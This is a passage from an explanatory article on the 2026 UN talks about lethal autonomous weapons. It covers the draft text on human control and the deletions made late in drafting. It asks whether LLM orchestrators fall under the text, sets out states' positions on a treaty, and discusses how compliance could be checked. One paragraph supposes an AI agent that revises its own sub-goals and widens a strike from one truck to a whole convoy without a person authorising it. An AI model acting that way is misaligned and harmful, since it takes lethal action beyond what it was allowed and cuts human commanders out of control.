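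He summarised the resulting text at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text characterizes lethal autonomous weapons and affirms that humanitarian law applies to them. It requires human judgment and control, and describes how people exercise them. It also covers risk reduction, responsibility and accountability. According to the ICRC's delegate, it affirms that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. A government therefore can't blame its software, but this doesn't settle which person is accountable.

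Italy's delegate described control and judgment as "exercised directly or indirectly", so limits that a commander sets before launch might be enough to meet the requirement for control. According to the UN transcript of 4 September, Türkiye stated for the record that the text doesn't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

### The late changes

The chair was still cutting the draft a day before the deadline. In the session of 3 September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained why he had removed what was then paragraph 34. Some delegations couldn't accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal, and Austria's delegate said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other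 issues. Because it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, the chair also softened the draft to require only that the weapon's use and effects "can be understood".

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that further cuts before the adoption removed mentions of design and development, ethical considerations, and the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. It also reports that the text now refers only to humanitarian law instead of all international law. The chair's summary uses the slightly wider phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict" for the rule on human control.

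Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria complained that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegate had said on 3 September that the main remaining work was to state the law accurately, since states belong to different treaties. Australia's delegate pointed out that some of the terms have separate technical meanings and preferred to require weapons to be "adequately" predictable and explainable, according to another United Nations transcript. Adding a qualifier like this would have met the technical objection while keeping the terms.

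Some of the provisions lost from the text matter more for AI agents than for older weapons. Norway's delegate regretted that the text doesn't require a person to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the experts to keep a similar safeguard. An agent that revises its own sub-goals might widen its search from one truck to a whole convoy, and under this rule a person would have had to authorise that sort of change. Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews after modifications, which would have covered at least some replacements of an orchestrator's LLM. An explainability rule would have been hard for any LLM to meet.

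The deletions don't legalize anything. Brazil's delegate noted that existing law already prohibits weapons whose effects users can't anticipate or limit, and regretted that the text doesn't say so. But a military lawyer who wants to stop an unpredictable agent will now have to argue from general rules instead of citing an agreed sentence.

### Whether the text covers an orchestrator

Whether the text covers an orchestrator depends on its connection to weapons, because an orchestrator isn't itself a weapon. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 characterized a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, and the later wording that Sari quotes is similar. An orchestrator that sends targets straight to armed drones fits this well. If one drone identifies three trucks, software in a data centre selects one and another drone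 attacks it, the combination has identified, selected and engaged a target without a person, even though no single machine did all three.

Whether the text covers a system also depends on the order the system is given. On the chair's reading, an order to attack a truck that an officer has already picked out should not bring the system under the text, but an order to attack "any blue truck on this road" should.

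The hard case is an orchestrator that waits for approval before each strike but could also work without it. The chair stated that the characterization depends on what a system can do, so the text would cover this orchestrator if an army could switch off the approval step in a menu, even while the step is on. The text would then also cover many systems that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous. A government could answer that a system lacks the capability until somebody changes its software. The chair's statement doesn't specify how large the required change must be for a system to fall outside the text.

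The text probably does not cover a planning agent that only recommends targets, at least if an officer reviews each target and passes it to a separate crew. Any rules based on the text would then not cover the Pentagon's Agent Network, as officials describe it, even if its recommendations largely determined what the crew attacked. Humanitarian law would still apply to each attack.

These readings have little legal force so far. Ireland and Colombia want future work to build on the chair's interpretation, while Türkiye considers the characterization merely descriptive.

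### Arguments for and against a treaty

American officials have long argued that autonomy can help armies comply with the law, as in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a US statement to the expert group. In September 2026 the US delegation asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. The request is reasonable, since the experts had not agreed on when to review modified weapons, but it postpones any commitment.

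Russia opposes new rules more openly. Its delegate said he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that these weapons could significantly reduce harm. He accepted that human control is important for compliance but wanted each state to choose its form. Under that approach, one army could require approval for every strike while another only set the area where the weapon may operate, and both could claim to comply.

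India warned against stigmatizing the technology or impeding legitimate research. Singapore shares the goal of binding rules but argued that a treaty would not be very effective without the states that have the most advanced weapons. This may be the best argument for waiting until those states agree to join, but waiting also lets them delay a treaty by staying out.

States that want a treaty say there has been enough discussion. Austria fears that separate national interpretations will undermine the law, and Mexico wants legal responses to keep up with the technology. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations by September, including 70 CCW members (about 55% of the membership). Norway suggested negotiating binding rules and practical guidelines together, which could let reluctant governments accept one even if they refuse the other.

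Besides banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, ICRC (2026) would limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. An ordinary truck full of shells would not qualify, because only its current use makes it a military objective. A person could still lawfully order a strike on that truck, but an autonomous weapon could not select it. This limit would remove much of the danger of hitting a farmer's truck by mistake, but it would also let some ammunition through.

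Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The UN human rights office warns that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly available to armed groups and criminals.

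### The November conference

The CCW's review conference considered the experts' work in November and ended early on 21 November. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. One objection would have been enough to block the proposal under the consensus rule.

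The conference instead gave the experts until 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said everyone settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to "begin drafting", as quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

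The mandate is a step forward because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The mandate's choice of verb probably matters less than the consensus rule. A mandate to "negotiate" would have committed states to a clearer goal, but any of them could still have blocked the result in 2028.

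### The vote in New York

A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, described it as a call "to negotiate an instrument". The General Assembly's 2025 resolution had only asked CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported 156 committee votes for that text, so support grew even though the newer resolution was more direct.

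The resolution isn't binding, but it shows a large majority that isn't visible in Geneva, where the talks run by consensus. At least 35 of the 163 states are outside the CCW, which has only 128 members. A majority could try to write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either of those treaties. South Africa and South Korea, among others, warned in September against moving or splitting the talks. A separate treaty could set stricter rules and discourage some suppliers and buyers, but it wouldn't bind the most advanced military powers unless they joined.

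### How anyone could check compliance

Inspectors can count missiles or look for stocks of mines, but two physically identical drones may carry different software. An army can also change that software in minutes, so inspectors who found a lawful version would know little about what the drone carried the next day.

Governments are also unlikely to hand over their code. Türkiye said that nothing in the September text should require states to share source code or training data. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law, which could build some trust, but each state would choose what to reveal. France's delegate listed "verification measures" among the text's contents, but probably meant checks that each state carries out itself.

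Even with full access to an LLM, inspectors could not tell from its billions of parameters which trucks it would select as targets. They would have to test it, which takes hundreds of trials for each setting.

As a more modest check, a state could deposit a digital fingerprint of its approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. After a disputed strike, inspectors could compare it with the fingerprint of the software on a captured or surviving drone, without learning how the software works. A match would show that the army used the approved version, but not that the version was any good.

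Records of decisions would be more useful. A drone's memory may not survive the explosion, but an orchestrator in a data centre can log every order, approval and target it selected. The traceability requirement that states dropped in September might have encouraged such logs. A government could still withhold or edit them. To prevent suspicion, the government could send sealed copies to an outside body as the strikes happened, but few armies would accept this during a war, because even the timing of the entries could reveal an operation.

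Physical limits are the easiest to check. A drone whose battery lasts 30 minutes can't search for ten hours, whatever software it carries, so inspectors could verify a treaty limit on search time by examining the aircraft. They have no comparable way to verify that a person looked at the picture before approving a strike.
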